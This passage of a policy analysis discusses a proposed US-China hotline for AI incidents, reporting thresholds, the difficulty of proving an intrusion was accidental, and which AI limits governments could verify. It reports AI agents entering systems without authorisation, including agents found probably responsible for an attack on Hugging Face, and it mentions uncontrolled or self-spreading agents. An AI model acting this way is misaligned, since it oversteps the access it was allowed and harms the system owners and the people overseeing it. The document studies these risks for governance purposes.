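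Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that the proposal before the summit was for alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent's examples were uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

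If an American company's agent had entered a Chinese health portal as one entered Australia's, Triolo's trigger would have required a call, while Chan's probably would not have. Triolo's version would give the two governments more practice, but it could lead to so many calls that officials stopped treating them as urgent. A workable compromise would be a routine written notice for any confirmed entry into the other country's systems, and an immediate call if the agent reached infrastructure or was still running.

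Triolo thinks the US and Chinese governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents to them, and then agree on when to tell each other. Since January 2026, California has required reports of critical AI safety incidents within 15 days, but its definition mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it might not cover an ordinary break-in. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within an hour, but this rule applies to the victim, not to the company whose agent caused the incident.

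A victim may know of an attack days before the developer learns that its agents carried it out. Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. Had the target been a Chinese power company, Beijing could have known about the intrusion for a week before Washington was able to explain it.

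So far, trade officials have handled the contact, and they do not routinely analyze intrusion logs. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, who could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should be reported quickly to both leaders.

One model is the 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia to pass warnings about cyber incidents through centres that already exchanged notices about missiles. In 2016 the Obama administration used that route to warn Moscow over interference in the American election. With a permanent desk, officials don't have to find a minister's telephone number, but the other side still has to answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese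 balloon in February 2023. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) urge Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular test messages would help.

Secrecy limits the use of a hotline for accidental intrusions. To show that an intrusion was an accident, the caller would have to explain which AI agent entered, what instructions it had and how it got in. This could reveal an unpatched flaw or the abilities of a secret model, and the victim's reply could reveal how its defenders detect intruders. If the agent belonged to an intelligence service, admitting the accident would mean admitting the operation. Triolo doubts that the channel will last unless both sides protect sensitive information.

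The receiving government also has reason to doubt the explanation, since a state could blame a deliberate attack on a runaway agent. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The most persuasive first message might contain little more than the addresses the agent used, the time it started and the steps taken to stop it. The victim could check those details against its own logs, and if the intrusion then stopped, the claim would gain some credibility.

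The September announcement gave no date for opening the channel, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two countries were creating, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later mentioned human control and more communication about AI risks, but not an operating channel.

### Which limits governments could check

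Outsiders could already check compliance with bans on publishing the strongest weights, on self-spreading agents and on destructive attacks on infrastructure, because each breach would leave evidence the violator doesn't control. Proving who was responsible would take longer, especially for an attack, and governments would have to act without being certain. Governments could also use satellites and intelligence to check compliance with a cap on the largest training runs, though with less confidence if a violator spread the work over many small sites.

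Capability tests, customer screening, proof of consent, containment of agents and flaw reporting can work among developers that cooperate. A government could inspect its own companies, but foreign governments would want assurance that it had done so properly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses one precedent, the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance without a formal treaty. China and the United States are both members. Reviewers could check whether a government makes its companies test models and report incidents, and they would not need to see the models or the test results. These reviews would not catch a government that colluded with one of its developers.

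Governments would mostly have to trust each other to follow rules on human approval of targets, the purpose of military AI agents, hidden access to foreign networks, and small-scale attacks with a model that a state already holds. Spies or defectors might expose a violation, but a government could not count on learning of it in time.
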